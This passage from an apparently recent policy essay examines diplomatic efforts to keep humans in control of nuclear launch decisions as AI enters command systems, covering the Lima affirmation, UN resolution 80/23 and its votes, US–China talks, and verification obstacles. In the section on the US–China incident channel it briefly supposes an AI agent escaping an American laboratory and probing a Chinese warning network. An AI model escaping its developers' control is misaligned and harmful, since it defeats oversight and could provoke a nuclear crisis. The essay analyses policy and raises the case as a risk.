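The numbers are invented, but they suggest that a promise needs to deter only about one in four would-be cheats from making it. A promise is harder to fake if governments make it specific, publish how they will carry it out, or turn it into law, because each step gives officials, legislators and allies something to hold them to. The Lima sentence has none of these features. Even if a promise of this kind is truthful, a rival learns nothing from it about the warning and planning software the rival may fear most.

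### The American statute

A month after Lima, Congress wrote part of the principle into the defence authorization act for fiscal 2025, the annual law that sets policy for the Pentagon. The act makes it US policy that the use of AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards. These safeguards cover how the weapons function, the validation of messages from those in command, and the principle that carrying out a president's decision requires "positive human actions".

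All three belong to the last part of the sequence, the weapons and the order sent to them. The statute is stronger in form than the 2022 paper but narrower in scope, since it leaves out the software that informs the president. Its language is also mild, because a statement of policy that uses "should" guides officials without creating a penalty. A 2023 bill would have had more force, because it would have barred federal spending on any autonomous system that launches a nuclear weapon without meaningful human control, but Congress did not pass it. In June 2026 Senator Mark Kelly introduced two more bills to protect human judgment and skills as the military adopts AI. Neither had passed by late November, according to Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*.

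The statute has some value as a signal to foreign governments because it is public and a president who ignored it would risk a fight with Congress. But Russia or China could not invoke it if the United States broke it, and a later Congress could repeal it in an annual bill of more than a thousand pages.

### The REAIM summits

The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), a separate series started by the Netherlands and South Korea, cover all military uses of AI and produce political commitments. The United States and China both endorsed the first summit's document, at The Hague in February 2023. In Seoul in September 2024, the United States endorsed the text and China did not. In A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, neither signed, and only about a third of the countries present did.

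Since the texts cover military AI in general, the refusals do not show that either power has changed its position on nuclear launch. The United States had endorsed the previous document under a different president. China had signed the first document, and it promised human control in Lima two months after declining the second. But the summits had offered the best chance for a wide group of states to build on those bilateral promises. Russia was never a likely participant, and the hosts had not invited it to the first summit.

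### Resolution 80/23, paragraph by paragraph

Six states without nuclear weapons tried a different approach in October 2025, when Mexico, Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati and Malta submitted a draft resolution to the First Committee, the General Assembly's committee for disarmament and international security. The United Nations' *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) lists them as the original sponsors. All six belong to the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, which no nuclear-armed state has joined. Their membership helps explain why the final text, the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), begins with disarmament and repeats "pending the total elimination of nuclear weapons" in each of its first three operative paragraphs.

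In the preamble, the Assembly warns that AI may reduce human control, distort the information that leaders receive and shorten the time they have to act. It also warns that AI may fail through malfunction, intrusion, biased training data or "hallucinations", the confident errors of language models. The Assembly takes note of the Lima affirmation and urges other states to issue similar ones. It also quotes the 2022 promise, but credits only France and Britain and omits the United States without explanation. The only benefit of AI it mentions is help with disarmament, such as better verification. It does not consider whether AI could make early-warning systems more accurate, and the three Western nuclear powers later objected to this omission.

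*Paragraph 1* contains the main demand, that people keep control and oversight of NC3 systems, "including those that integrate artificial intelligence technology". The word "including" makes the paragraph broader than the resolution's title, because it also covers systems without AI. The paragraph would therefore apply to Perimeter, but the Assembly defines neither control nor oversight, so it is unclear whether that system's few duty officers would be enough. "Demands" is a strong verb for the Assembly to use, but it has no legal force here, and the paragraph does not name the states that must comply.

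In paragraph 2, the Assembly urges nuclear-weapon states to publish national policies stating that NC3 systems with AI will remain under human control and oversight, and that they "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". The policies should affirm this principle and explain how it works in practice. States should report on this to relevant forums, voluntarily and without prejudice to national security.

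If governments did this, their promises would be harder to fake, as the reassurance game requires. But the paragraph's request is addressed to "nuclear-weapon states", which strictly means the P5, so India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea could argue that it doesn't cover them. The ban on software that "initiates" decisions is also hard to apply to decision support. A program that detects a launch and, unprompted, sends the president a ranked list of strikes has arguably initiated a decision, even though a person makes it.

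In paragraph 3 the Assembly stresses the urgent need for common understandings, confidence-building measures and "other appropriate measures". Confidence-building measures, such as exchanging information, reduce suspicion without limiting weapons. The work may take place in the UN's disarmament bodies, in meetings of the parties to existing treaties, or in regional forums. A treaty could count as an appropriate measure, but the Assembly does not call for one, create a drafting group or set a deadline. In paragraph 4 it puts the subject on the provisional agenda of the 2026 session.

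The resolution therefore does little more than create a place for discussion. Its operative paragraphs do not cover launch on warning, how long a leader should have to decide, or conventional and cyber weapons that could threaten another state's nuclear forces. They cover AI in missiles or submarines only if it is part of the command system. The Assembly also did not ask the secretary-general for a report, a common way to keep work on a subject going between sessions.

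### How the nine voted

The First Committee approved the draft on 6 November 2025 by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The full Assembly adopted it on 1 December by 118 to 9, again with 44 abstentions. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists the nine opponents as Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, North Korea, France, Israel, Russia, Britain and the United States.

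Six of those nine have nuclear weapons. The other three nuclear-armed states, China, India and Pakistan, abstained, according to an analysis by RSIS, a graduate school of international studies in Singapore. The resolution therefore passed without the support of any nuclear-armed state.

The six should not be counted as opponents of human control. France and Britain voted against a text that quotes their own promise with approval, and the United States voted against one that cites the Lima affirmation as an example for others. On the same day, the Assembly adopted a resolution on military AI in general by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. North Korea, Israel, Russia and the United States opposed that resolution too, but France and Britain did not, and China, India and Pakistan did not abstain. So for these five of the nine nuclear-armed states, the nuclear subject or the sponsors' handling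 of it made the difference.

The general resolution also led to more activity than the nuclear one, which produced an agenda item. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) reports that the general resolution led to a three-day exchange among governments and outside organisations in Geneva in June 2026, the first of its kind under UN auspices.

Analysts disagree about how much that item matters. RSIS's analysts see it as the start of a lasting forum in which states without nuclear weapons can shape expectations. The Observer Research Foundation's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), from an Indian think tank, is more reserved and points to great-power rivalry, uneven national commitments and the divide between states with nuclear weapons and those without. The vote supports the more reserved view for now, because none of the nine nuclear-armed states voted in favour,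 though a forum can develop a norm over many years.

### India speaks up

India clarified its position in a 2026 statement to the Conference on Disarmament, the UN-linked negotiating body in Geneva, when it said that human judgment must remain central to nuclear decisions. Ballawar (2026), in *Human Control and India’s Nuclear Doctrine in Age of AI*, finds that the statement expresses the same conviction as the resolution on which India had abstained.

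On 19 October 2026, Manish Tewari, a member of India's parliament, spoke for India in the First Committee. According to News India Times (2026), he acknowledged that AI in nuclear command and control "raises real questions" and said that India supports the principle that humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

The principle has about the same scope as the Lima sentence, covering the decision to use nuclear weapons but not warning or planning software. India stated it in a formal UN debate, so other governments can quote it to India, but a principle that a state "espouses" is not yet a duty. In the same speech, India said it was prepared to turn its promises not to use nuclear weapons first or against states that have none into multilateral legal arrangements. As News India Times reports the speech, the offer did not extend to human control. India is therefore open in principle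 to binding rules on nuclear use, and supporters of a treaty could ask whether it would accept them on human control too.

### The other four

Comparable statements by Russia, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea are hard to find. Jensen and colleagues count seven states that have affirmed human control in some form. If those seven include the five governments already discussed, they must also include two of these four. The difficulty is partly that such a count depends on how vague a statement can be and still qualify.

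Russia joined the P5 statement of January 2022, which includes a sentence on unintended use. Neither that sentence nor the missile commander Karakaev's remark that replacing the human is "currently impractical" is a promise to keep humans in control. Karakaev's remark describes current technology and does not commit his government to any future policy.

Pakistan said it abstained on resolution 80/23 because the text overlooked risks outside nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) and differences between national practices. That explanation concerns what a rule should cover and leaves open what Pakistan itself would accept.

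Israel does not acknowledge having nuclear weapons, so it can hardly publish a rule for using them. It might be able to make a promise about how it would use any military AI instead, but other states would have to infer that the promise covered its nuclear forces.

North Korea's 2022 law on nuclear forces, by contrast, says that if an enemy attack endangers the command system, a nuclear strike follows "automatically and immediately" under a plan the leadership has approved in advance. The law also gives Kim Jong Un sole authority over the weapons. "Automatically" may mean only that officers have standing orders to fire if he is dead or unreachable, and nothing in the law requires software to do it. But the provision has the same purpose as Perimeter, and a treaty that required a human decision at the time of launch would probably conflict with it. Allowing the decision to be made in advance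 would avoid that conflict, but it would also permit much of what Lowther and McGiffin proposed for the United States.

### Was there a second resolution in 2026?

Paragraph 4 gave the Assembly reason to return to the subject in autumn 2026. On 27 October, its First Committee adopted Japan's annual resolution on abolishing nuclear weapons by 150 votes to 7, with 25 abstentions, according to Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026). A week later, Mexico's foreign minister, Roberto Velasco, said that his country was promoting an international initiative to stop AI from making decisions on the use of weapons of mass destruction, a term that usually also covers chemical and biological weapons.

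Luna (2026), in *México busca impedir que IA decida uso de armas de destrucción masiva*, reports the minister's remarks but no vote. It is unclear whether Mexico submitted a successor to resolution 80/23 and, if so, whether the committee voted on it. A second roll call would be useful evidence because India had affirmed the central principle in the same committee two weeks before Velasco spoke. If India abstained again, that would suggest that its difficulty lies in the wording or the forum rather than the principle.

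### The US–China dialogue and incident channel

By then the United States and China were discussing AI directly. During Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026, they agreed to set up a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which match closely. The White House uses "super intelligence" (SI), the Trump administration's official term for AI since 2026, where the Chinese State Council uses "AI". The White House expected the next exchange "by November 2026" and the State Council "in November 2026".

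In both texts, the purpose of the dialogue is to exchange views on "risks and benefits". The passages on AI do not mention nuclear weapons or military use, and they do not define an incident. The channel could still matter in a nuclear crisis. Suppose an AI agent escaped from an American laboratory and began probing a Chinese warning network. Chinese officers would have to decide whether an attack was starting, and a quick message from Washington might help. But Beijing could not check whether the message was true, which was also the weakness of the Pentagon's draft reply to Brezhnev in 1979.

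It is uncertain whether the November exchange took place. Sputnik's *Trump, Xi Agree AI Should Not Be Allowed to Decide on Major* (2026), published on 20 November, links to an 11 November report by the same Russian state agency, and the link's address refers to the launch of a new US–China AI dialogue. According to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, a Bloomberg report, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had previously met China's vice premier He Lifeng to create a dialogue in which the two sides could notify each other of AI threats. These reports make some contact likely, but they do not establish that the scheduled session happened, who attended or whether nuclear command came up.

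### Shenzhen, 19 November 2026

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, China, during the annual summit of Asia-Pacific economies. They also held a three-way meeting with Vladimir Putin, the first between leaders of their countries. Both meetings produced results, but only one concerned AI.

The Trump–Xi understanding is known from Bessent, who told CNBC the next day that the two presidents had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He added that SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". A Reuters report in the Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, gives a third version from the same interview, that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

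The first version applies to any military decision, however small, while the other two apply only to major ones. Nobody has defined "major", though a nuclear strike would surely qualify. The understanding therefore seems broader than the Lima affirmation, covering much of conventional warfare as well as nuclear launch. But it is also weaker, because Lima required human control, whereas a person could be "involved" by watching a screen while software chose the targets. In Bessent's first version, the software makes the decision.

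The understanding is also weaker in form than Lima, because according to VOA it appears in none of the written statements released after the talks. China had therefore not committed itself in writing to Bessent's wording, and since he gave three versions, it is unclear which words the presidents used, if they settled on any. Trump was less specific. Frudd reports that he spoke at the White House of "joint guardrails" and told Fox News that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes". Trump did not mention nuclear weapons in either remark. Anews' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026) reports that Bessent did bring them up, but as a separate subject, saying there had been a "very robust discussion" of how to contain their growth.

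We cannot tell from Bessent's evidence whether Trump and Xi discussed the ten words of the Lima affirmation. A government that wanted to preserve the affirmation could have repeated those words in writing. On a charitable reading, Trump has accepted the principle of his predecessor's promise and applied it more widely, despite his dislike of regulation. That would be significant, because a promise that survives a change of party is more credible than one tied to a single leader.

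The three-way meeting produced a declaration, which China's state news agency and the Kremlin released, according to The Asian Age's *Trump, Xi, Putin Agree on 'Peace Declaration'*. Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit With Nuclear Arms Control* reports that the White House issued a statement with the same central points on nuclear risk. The declaration has four articles, on UN reform, petroleum supplies, the immunity of state officials and nuclear weapons. In the last, the leaders reaffirm that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, and say their countries will hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. The declaration, as published in Global Times' *Full text* (2026), does not mention AI, human control or nuclear command.

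The declaration repeats the sentence about nuclear war from the P5 statement of 2022 but covers accidents less fully. It omits the earlier promise to strengthen national measures against unauthorised or unintended use, and the statement that the signatories' weapons are not aimed at one another. It adds the dialogue. Lotz (2026), in *Trump, Putin and Xi end historic nuclear summit with no major deal*, points out that the declaration has no timetable for negotiations and no specific reductions.

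Xi also proposed regular high-level exchanges and a way for the three powers to communicate in a crisis. According to City News Service's *China, Russia and US Issue Peace Declaration*, he warned that mistrust could turn minor friction into major conflict, again without mentioning AI. A shared crisis line would help after a false alarm, whether a faulty chip or a language model caused it, but the declaration does not include one.

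The promised dialogue on nuclear risks is now the most direct opportunity for the United States, China and Russia to discuss AI in nuclear command together. It would include Russia, which the Lima affirmation left out, but not Britain and France, which in 2022 made the broadest promise of human control, or India, which has made the most recent one.

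## Why do the nuclear-armed states resist a binding rule?

The United States, Britain, France and Russia all asked for a recorded vote on Mexico's draft of resolution 80/23 in the First Committee, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025). Without such a request, the committee could have adopted the draft by consensus. The committee also voted separately on paragraph 4, which only put the subject on the next year's agenda, and seven states voted against it.

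Governments may explain their votes to the committee, and these explanations are the best public evidence of what they object to. But a government can give whichever reason sounds best, and one that votes against a UN recommendation might still accept a treaty it had helped write elsewhere.

### The United States

The United States explained its vote jointly with Britain and France. In France's *Explanation of vote* (2025), delivered for all three, they complained that the draft did "not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits" of AI. (France dated this statement 31 October, and it was made after the vote, so the Arms Control Association's date of 6 November for the vote is probably wrong.) The three governments then repeated in full their 2022 promise of human control. The Trump administration thus endorsed the broadest promise of the Biden years, so its vote was almost certainly not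 a rejection of human control.

The complaint about benefits is accurate, since the only benefits the Assembly mentions concern disarmament. But it is a weak reason for voting no, because the demand for human control does not forbid any use of AI that leaves people in charge. Australia and Japan made the same complaint, but Australia voted yes and Japan abstained. The United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025), an automatic transcript, records Egypt's delegate saying that Mexico had already given up much of the draft's ambition to seek agreement and that the nuclear-weapon states "still elected to turn their back". If he was right, a more balanced text might not have won their votes.

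The American objection to the committee's other resolution, on military AI in general, went much further. Bjertén and Varella (2025), in *A New World Order Requires Bold Action*, quote the US delegation's warning against "a global governance regime designed to institute centralised control over a critical technology". The delegation added that trying to settle the future of AI at the UN would be "a gross violation of national sovereignty". This objection is to international control of AI as such, and would apply more strongly to a treaty than to a resolution. It is also specific to one administration, since the United States had voted for a similar text a year earlier.

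The United States also has an older objection to universal rules about nuclear weapons. In the same debate it rejected a global, legally binding promise not to use them against states that have none. It prefers to make such promises region by region, in the protocols of nuclear-weapon-free zones, where it can weigh its relations with the states concerned. It therefore accepts binding limits on nuclear conduct in principle, but wants to choose which states benefit.

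### Russia

Russia mainly cited the forum and the timing. The United Nations' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025), another automatic transcript, records the Russian delegate as saying that governments should not separate AI in nuclear systems from "the broader context of strategic stability". Strategic stability usually means a situation where no nuclear power has reason to strike first. Russian officials also use the term to cover missile defences and long-range conventional weapons, so the phrase ties a rule on AI to some of the hardest subjects in arms control.

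He also wanted the discussion to take place "primarily among states possessing nuclear weapons potential" because the subject was extremely sensitive. He called the draft premature because governments had not agreed on what "artificial intelligence" or "human control" meant. Without agreed terms, he said, any commitment would be speculative and open to many interpretations.

The point about definitions is fair. Switzerland voted for the draft but still complained that it ignored what was specific to human control of nuclear weapons. But Russia also voted against the general resolution on military AI, which set up the June 2026 exchange in Geneva where governments could have worked on the terms. A state can put off a rule indefinitely if it refuses to make commitments before the terms are defined and votes against the talks that might define them.

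The preference for talks among nuclear-armed states is more promising, because the dialogue on nuclear risks that Putin, Trump and Xi promised in Shenzhen would largely satisfy it.

### China

China abstained. Its comments in the same debate on a different draft, Japan's annual resolution on nuclear disarmament, suggest some reasons. The Chinese delegate said that the states with the largest arsenals should make deep cuts first, to create the conditions for others to join. He also opposed uniform standards of openness, arguing that nuclear forces differ in size, policy and surroundings, so each state should decide what to disclose.

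Applying these views to AI is an inference, but they fit an abstention quite well. In resolution 80/23, the UN General Assembly asked for published policies on human control. That request comes close to the common standard China dislikes, even though it left each state free to decide how much to reveal.

China and the United States disagree about international rules on AI. At the Security Council in September 2026, China called for limits on the technology and close cooperation on safety, while the American representative rejected global governance, according to the Russian technology site CNews (2026), in *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ*.

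### France and Britain

France and Britain gave the same reason as the United States, but they did not join its campaign against UN work on military AI. Neither voted against the general resolution. The United States also opposed a new UN group of scientists on verifying nuclear disarmament, which France supported.

Their joint statement suggests a second motive. The three governments reject any argument that the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons reflects or helps develop customary law. All six sponsors of the AI draft belong to that treaty, but the draft does not mention it, and France did not give it as a reason for this vote. Still, a government that worries about UN texts giving rise to customary law has a motive to vote against a demand about its nuclear command system, even one it already meets.

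The three also objected to another draft because it described their promises to defend allies with nuclear weapons as "hastening nuclear decision-making". They evidently object to any suggestion that their own deterrence policies shorten the time for a decision. Negotiators who wanted a treaty to cover decision time as well as the final launch would immediately face the same objection.

### India and Pakistan

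India explained its abstention on 3 November 2025. Its delegate affirmed the principle of human decision, which India repeated a year later. But he said the subject was complex, states lacked a common understanding of the concepts, AI could improve command systems, and nobody should stigmatise a whole technology. None of these points is an objection to a legal duty. India also told the committee that national moratoria on making nuclear material were "voluntary, reversible, and not verifiable", and that a treaty would be better on each count. By the same reasoning, a treaty on human control would be better than a set of promises.

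India would insist on its status. It calls itself a nuclear-weapon state and says that this is not "a status for others to grant". It would probably reject a treaty that the P5 wrote for themselves and then opened to India as a lesser kind of party. But giving India equal rank would trouble governments that want the Non-Proliferation Treaty to keep recognizing only five nuclear-weapon states.

An agreement among the United States, Russia and China would also leave the rivalry between India and Pakistan unchanged. India had a deadly border clash with China in 2020 and a four-day conflict with Pakistan in 2025. The Observer Research Foundation sees little sign that India will automate its nuclear command soon, but argues that India should not bind itself to a rigid doctrine while armies in Ukraine and West Asia are adopting AI so quickly. Pakistan in turn watches India, which has larger conventional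 forces.

India and Pakistan also want different rules. Pakistan complained that resolution 80/23 overlooked risks outside nuclear command, which suggests it would want a treaty to cover risks such as conventional strikes on nuclear forces. India is building what the Observer Research Foundation calls strategic non-nuclear capabilities, which a treaty that broad would constrain.

India and Pakistan also disagree about whether to negotiate arms control regionally. In November 2026, India and Israel cast the only votes against a Pakistani resolution on regional control of conventional arms, which 180 states supported. Under the resolution, states with greater military capabilities bear particular responsibility for regional agreements, according to Arab News' *Three Pakistan-backed UN arms control resolutions pass amid Indian, Israeli opposition*. In South Asia that means India. India has long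 answered that its security concerns extend beyond the region, by which it chiefly means China. A global rule on human control would suit India better than a regional one, and Pakistan could accept it if India were bound too. But a treaty without China would give India an excuse to stay out, which would in turn give Pakistan one.

### How rivalry gets in the way

*Concern over who gains more.* Two rivals can both gain from an agreement and still fail to reach it, because each fears that the other will turn a larger gain into power. The political scientist Joseph Grieco put this in a formula. If a state gets *V* from a deal and its rival gets *W*, the deal is worth

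*U* = *V* − *k*(*W* − *V*)

to the first state, where *k* measures how much it minds falling behind. Suppose both states have 2 without a deal, and a deal would give A 4 and B 6. If A cares only about itself, *k* is 0 and the deal is worth 4, so A signs. If *k* is 1, the deal is worth 4 − 2 = 2 and A is indifferent. If *k* is any higher, A refuses an agreement that would have doubled its own payoff.

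The dispute over fissile material, the plutonium and enriched uranium in warheads, shows how an equal rule can favour one side. The United States, Britain and France have stopped producing it for weapons, and in the 2025 debate they urged the one nuclear-weapon state that had not declared a halt, meaning China, to do the same. A halt by everyone would favour the United States, which already has far more warheads than China. India objects to Pakistan's regional text for a similar reason.

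This problem should be smaller for a ban on machine launch. No state is known to have a system that it would have to give up, so *W* − *V* is close to zero and even a very jealous government loses little by signing. Limits on decision support are harder, because a state with better sensors and software would give up more than a state without them.

Nuclear-armed states resist a binding rule partly because they benefit from ambiguity about their command systems. A government that describes its system in detail helps an enemy to deceive it, jam it or destroy the parts that matter. Ambiguity can also deter an attack. An enemy might be tempted to kill Russia's leaders if it thought this would stop retaliation, and uncertainty about Russia's Perimeter retaliation system reduces that temptation. If Russia declared that Perimeter could never fire without a few officers in a bunker, an enemy would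 know to target those officers.

The United States is hardly more open. Strategic Command calls AI integral to its mission, but the Pentagon has published no list of the functions that software performs in nuclear command. A rule would threaten this secrecy only to the extent that it required disclosure. Governments that have promised human control revealed almost nothing about their systems by doing so, but inspections would require them to reveal more.

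A government that expects the leader in AI to dominate warfare will be wary of any rule that might slow its progress in AI, even one that does little harm by itself. In September 2026, Donald Trump told the UN that the United States was well ahead of China and everyone else in AI and intended to stay there, CNews reports. The Arms Control Association links the American votes of 2025 to the same ambition. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, replied to the American position at the Security Council by accusing some major powers of trying to preserve their superiority through monopoly.

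The states also disagree about civilian AI. On 25 November 2026, another UN committee approved a Russian draft on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, over American and European objections, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). Western states particularly objected to its passages on sharing technology and preventing monopolies. The draft excludes military uses. Russia was therefore willing to have the UN discuss civilian AI a year after it had called the UN's discussion of nuclear AI premature.

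This belief is a poor reason to resist a binding rule on launch decisions, because no state would become the leader in AI by letting software fire its missiles. The fear is about precedent. American delegates spoke of "starting down" a path towards central control, and they might see a narrow treaty as the first step.

A state can link arms control to other disputes, either by making its consent depend on a concession elsewhere or by walking out of talks to punish an unrelated act. China suspended its arms control talks with the United States in July 2024 because of American arms sales to Taiwan. Russia has repeatedly refused to discuss nuclear arms separately from Western support for Ukraine.

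Missile defence has a closer connection to the subject. The United States is developing a national shield called Golden Dome, which Russia and China jointly condemned in 2025. Suppose that 60 Chinese missiles would survive an American first strike and that the shield could stop 50 of them. China would have 10 left for retaliation, and might decide to launch on warning before losing any, which would give it more reason to automate its assessment of an attack. (The numbers are invented, and no one knows how well the shield would work.)

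Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China on security grounds, which may make China more wary of a binding rule. Shen (2025), in *Statement by H.E. Ambassador SHEN Jian at the Thematic Debate*, told the First Committee that an unnamed country was using cybersecurity as a tool "to suppress others". Chinese officials who see American security arguments this way may expect a proposal on military AI to be another attempt to hold China back, or may ask for chips in return for agreeing to it.

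Linking a rule on human control to other disputes quickly lowers the odds of success. If the rule had a 50 per cent chance by itself but also had to wait for two other disputes to be settled, each with a 20 per cent chance, its odds would fall to 2 per cent (0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2), assuming the three were independent. Linkage can also help negotiators, since a state that gains little from one part of a package may accept it for the sake of another. A rule that places almost no burden on its parties needs that help less.

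### The three-power problem

The United States wants China in the next round of nuclear arms control. The US *Explanation of vote* (2025) blames stalled disarmament on Russia's new weapons and on China's refusal to hold serious talks during the largest nuclear build-up since the Cold War, rather than on "a shortage of conferences, working groups, or joint statements". New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces, has since expired.

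China replies that its arsenal is far smaller. The American military stockpile is about six times as large as China's, and the Russian about seven times. If all three states halved their stockpiles, the United States would keep 1,850 warheads, Russia about 2,150 and China 300, so China would still be outnumbered by the same ratio. When Japan's 2025 draft referred to the three states with the largest arsenals, China protested that the phrase was new and would help "a certain nuclear superpower" avoid its duties. The committee kept the paragraph by 95 votes to 3, but 57 states abstained, so many others had doubts. South Africa was unhappy that the wording seemed to drop a successor to New START in favour of a framework that included a third power.

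An equal ceiling would not solve the problem either. If the United States, Russia and China could each have 1,000 warheads, the United States would face 2,000 in the hands of two rivals that might act together. If the United States demanded 2,000 for itself, Russia would lose the rough equality it has had with America for half a century, and China would have to accept permanent inferiority. Russia also wants French and British weapons included in the total. No set of numbers would resolve both Washington's and Beijing's worries, though both are reasonable.

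Unlike a limit on arsenals, a rule of conduct does not require states to agree on who is ahead. "Software may not decide to launch a nuclear weapon" means the same for a state with 50 warheads as for one with 4,000. The Biden–Xi affirmation in Lima is the best evidence that this difference matters, because China made it without first asking the United States to reduce its arsenal. In 2024 China also proposed that the P5 negotiate a treaty promising not to use nuclear weapons first against one another. That treaty would be a binding rule of conduct with no numerical limits, so China is evidently open to some nuclear treaties even though it refuses limits on its arsenal.

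The dispute could return if the rule became more demanding. A duty to give leaders a minimum time for decision would be hardest on a state whose missiles might not survive a first strike, and a duty to publish details of command systems would expose a small force more than a large one. American officials who say that the world has enough joint statements may also regard a ban on machine launch as a way for China to look cooperative while it goes on building missiles. To support the ban, they would have to accept that preventing an accidental war is worth a separate agreement, whatever happens to the size of arsenals.

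### Is rivalry really the cause?

Having nuclear weapons predicts how states voted on resolution 80/23 much better than rivalry does. None of the nine nuclear-armed states voted in favour. If rivalry explained the votes, allies should have voted together and against their rivals. The United States, Britain and France did vote together, but Russia voted with them, and India abstained alongside China and Pakistan, the two states it plans against.

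The nine nuclear-armed states share an interest in keeping other states from writing rules for their weapons. Russia expressed that interest when it asked for talks mainly among nuclear-armed states, and the United States, Britain and France defended it when they denied that the treaty banning nuclear weapons could affect their obligations. But this shared interest cannot fully explain their resistance, since they split over the group of scientists on verification. The United States and Russia cast the only two votes against the group, while France and India supported it. Washington objected to the cost, and Moscow objected to designing verification methods before there was a treaty to apply them to.

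China's behaviour in 2024 also suggests that rivalry alone does not explain the resistance. At the Seoul summit, China declined a text, adopted by 60 of about 100 countries, that promised to keep nuclear weapons under human control, according to GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment* (2024). It affirmed the same principle with the United States, its main rival, in Lima soon afterwards, so in Seoul it probably objected to the forum or to other parts of the document. The change of president is an even simpler explanation for the American reversal on military AI between 2024 and 2025, since the rivalry with China and Russia was much the same in both years.

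Rivalry still explains much that these votes do not measure. Britain and France are allies of the United States, but they keep their command systems secret from Russia, so they may have voted no for fear of revealing something to an enemy. Rivals have also found it easiest to agree on a single sentence about the final decision, and have avoided saying what it requires of their warning and planning software. This would be expected if they accept the principle but distrust each other over the details.

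The two explanations call for different remedies. If the nuclear-armed states object to outsiders making the rules, they could negotiate among themselves and invite others to join later. If the problem is distrust, changing the forum will not help much, and the rule would have to be narrow enough for a state to accept without exposing its command system. The promised dialogue among the United States, Russia and China could help show which explanation is right. Russia could not object there that states without nuclear weapons were setting the terms, so it would have to give another reason if it still refused a written ban on machine launch.

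## Could anyone check that the rule was kept?

If the United States, Russia and China agreed in writing to keep software from launching nuclear weapons, each would want to know whether the other two were complying. They have long had a good way to check on missiles. A silo takes a long time to build, stays where it is and shows up in satellite photographs, so an analyst can count the silos and compare the total with the treaty. Inspectors covered much of what satellites missed. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes how START I, a treaty that cut American and Soviet strategic forces, let each side keep inspectors at some of the other's facilities around the clock. The inspectors examined every vehicle and container large enough to hold an item that the treaty limited.

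Installing software that can launch missiles would not change how the missile, the silo or the crew look, and the violation might be a single setting. Perimeter and the automatic mode of Lowther and McGiffin's proposed system were both meant for use only in a crisis. An inspector visiting in peacetime would have found both switched off, and an officer could have turned either on an hour later.

Reading the code would not show whether the rule was kept either. Fujimoto and Benz point out that nuclear inspectors measure physical things, and that another trained expert can check the measurement. The INF Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet land-based missiles of intermediate range, and its inspectors had to distinguish the banned SS-20 from the permitted SS-25. The two missiles looked the same from outside, so the inspectors measured the neutrons coming from the warheads. No comparable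 instrument exists for AI. Researchers are trying to predict what a neural network will do by examining its internal workings, but their methods do not yet produce evidence that experts everywhere would accept.

### The transparency-security trade-off

States rarely limit their weapons, and secrecy alone does not explain why, because a government can always let its rival inspect them. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that governments usually refuse because of a transparency-security trade-off: inspection thorough enough to reveal cheating may also reveal weaknesses that an enemy can exploit.

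In their model, state B can try to arm in secret, and state A can respond by arming too or by attacking. The two can instead make a deal in which B does not arm and A gives it better terms in their other disputes. A must have a good enough chance of detecting a violation to deter B from cheating, which Coe and Vaynman call the transparency requirement. Under the security requirement, A must not learn so much that it would do better to attack or out-arm B than to keep the deal. Leaving out the discount on future payoffs, B has no reason to cheat in secret if

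[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)]*S* ≥ *λW* − *k*

Here *λ* is the chance that an attempt to arm succeeds in a given period, *τ* is the chance that A detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded, *S* is the most A can offer B for complying, *W* is what B would gain from the new weapons, and *k* is the cost of trying. B loses *S* even if it succeeds, on the assumption that a newly armed state reveals its weapons to bargain with them.

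If inspection exposed only cheating, the two states could always find a deal, however strong the temptation to cheat, and the monitoring would never have to be perfect. They can also do without inspectors if A's spies and satellites detect enough cheating. No deal is possible only when A needs inspectors and B cannot safely admit them.

Iraq obstructed UN weapons inspectors for years after the 1991 Gulf War, although it had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological programs by 1996. It did so mostly at sites such as Saddam Hussein's palaces and the offices of the security service that had hidden the weapons and also guarded him. The United States was trying to overthrow Saddam, and the CIA had penetrated the inspection teams, so he had good reason to fear that a thorough search of his palaces would help somebody kill him. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of guilt,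 which contributed to the 2003 war.

Between the world wars, the naval powers limited battleships without inspections, since nobody could build one unnoticed. They failed to limit armies and air forces, for which France insisted on inspections. Britain refused, partly because inspectors would have seen how little it had, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard". Talks on freezing missile numbers failed in 1964, but SALT I succeeded in 1972, after satellites had improved enough to replace inspectors. For the INF Treaty, the United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then concluded that it could not accept them on its own soil. It later devised a sensor that would show whether a missile leaving a factory was of the banned type, without revealing how the permitted ones worked.

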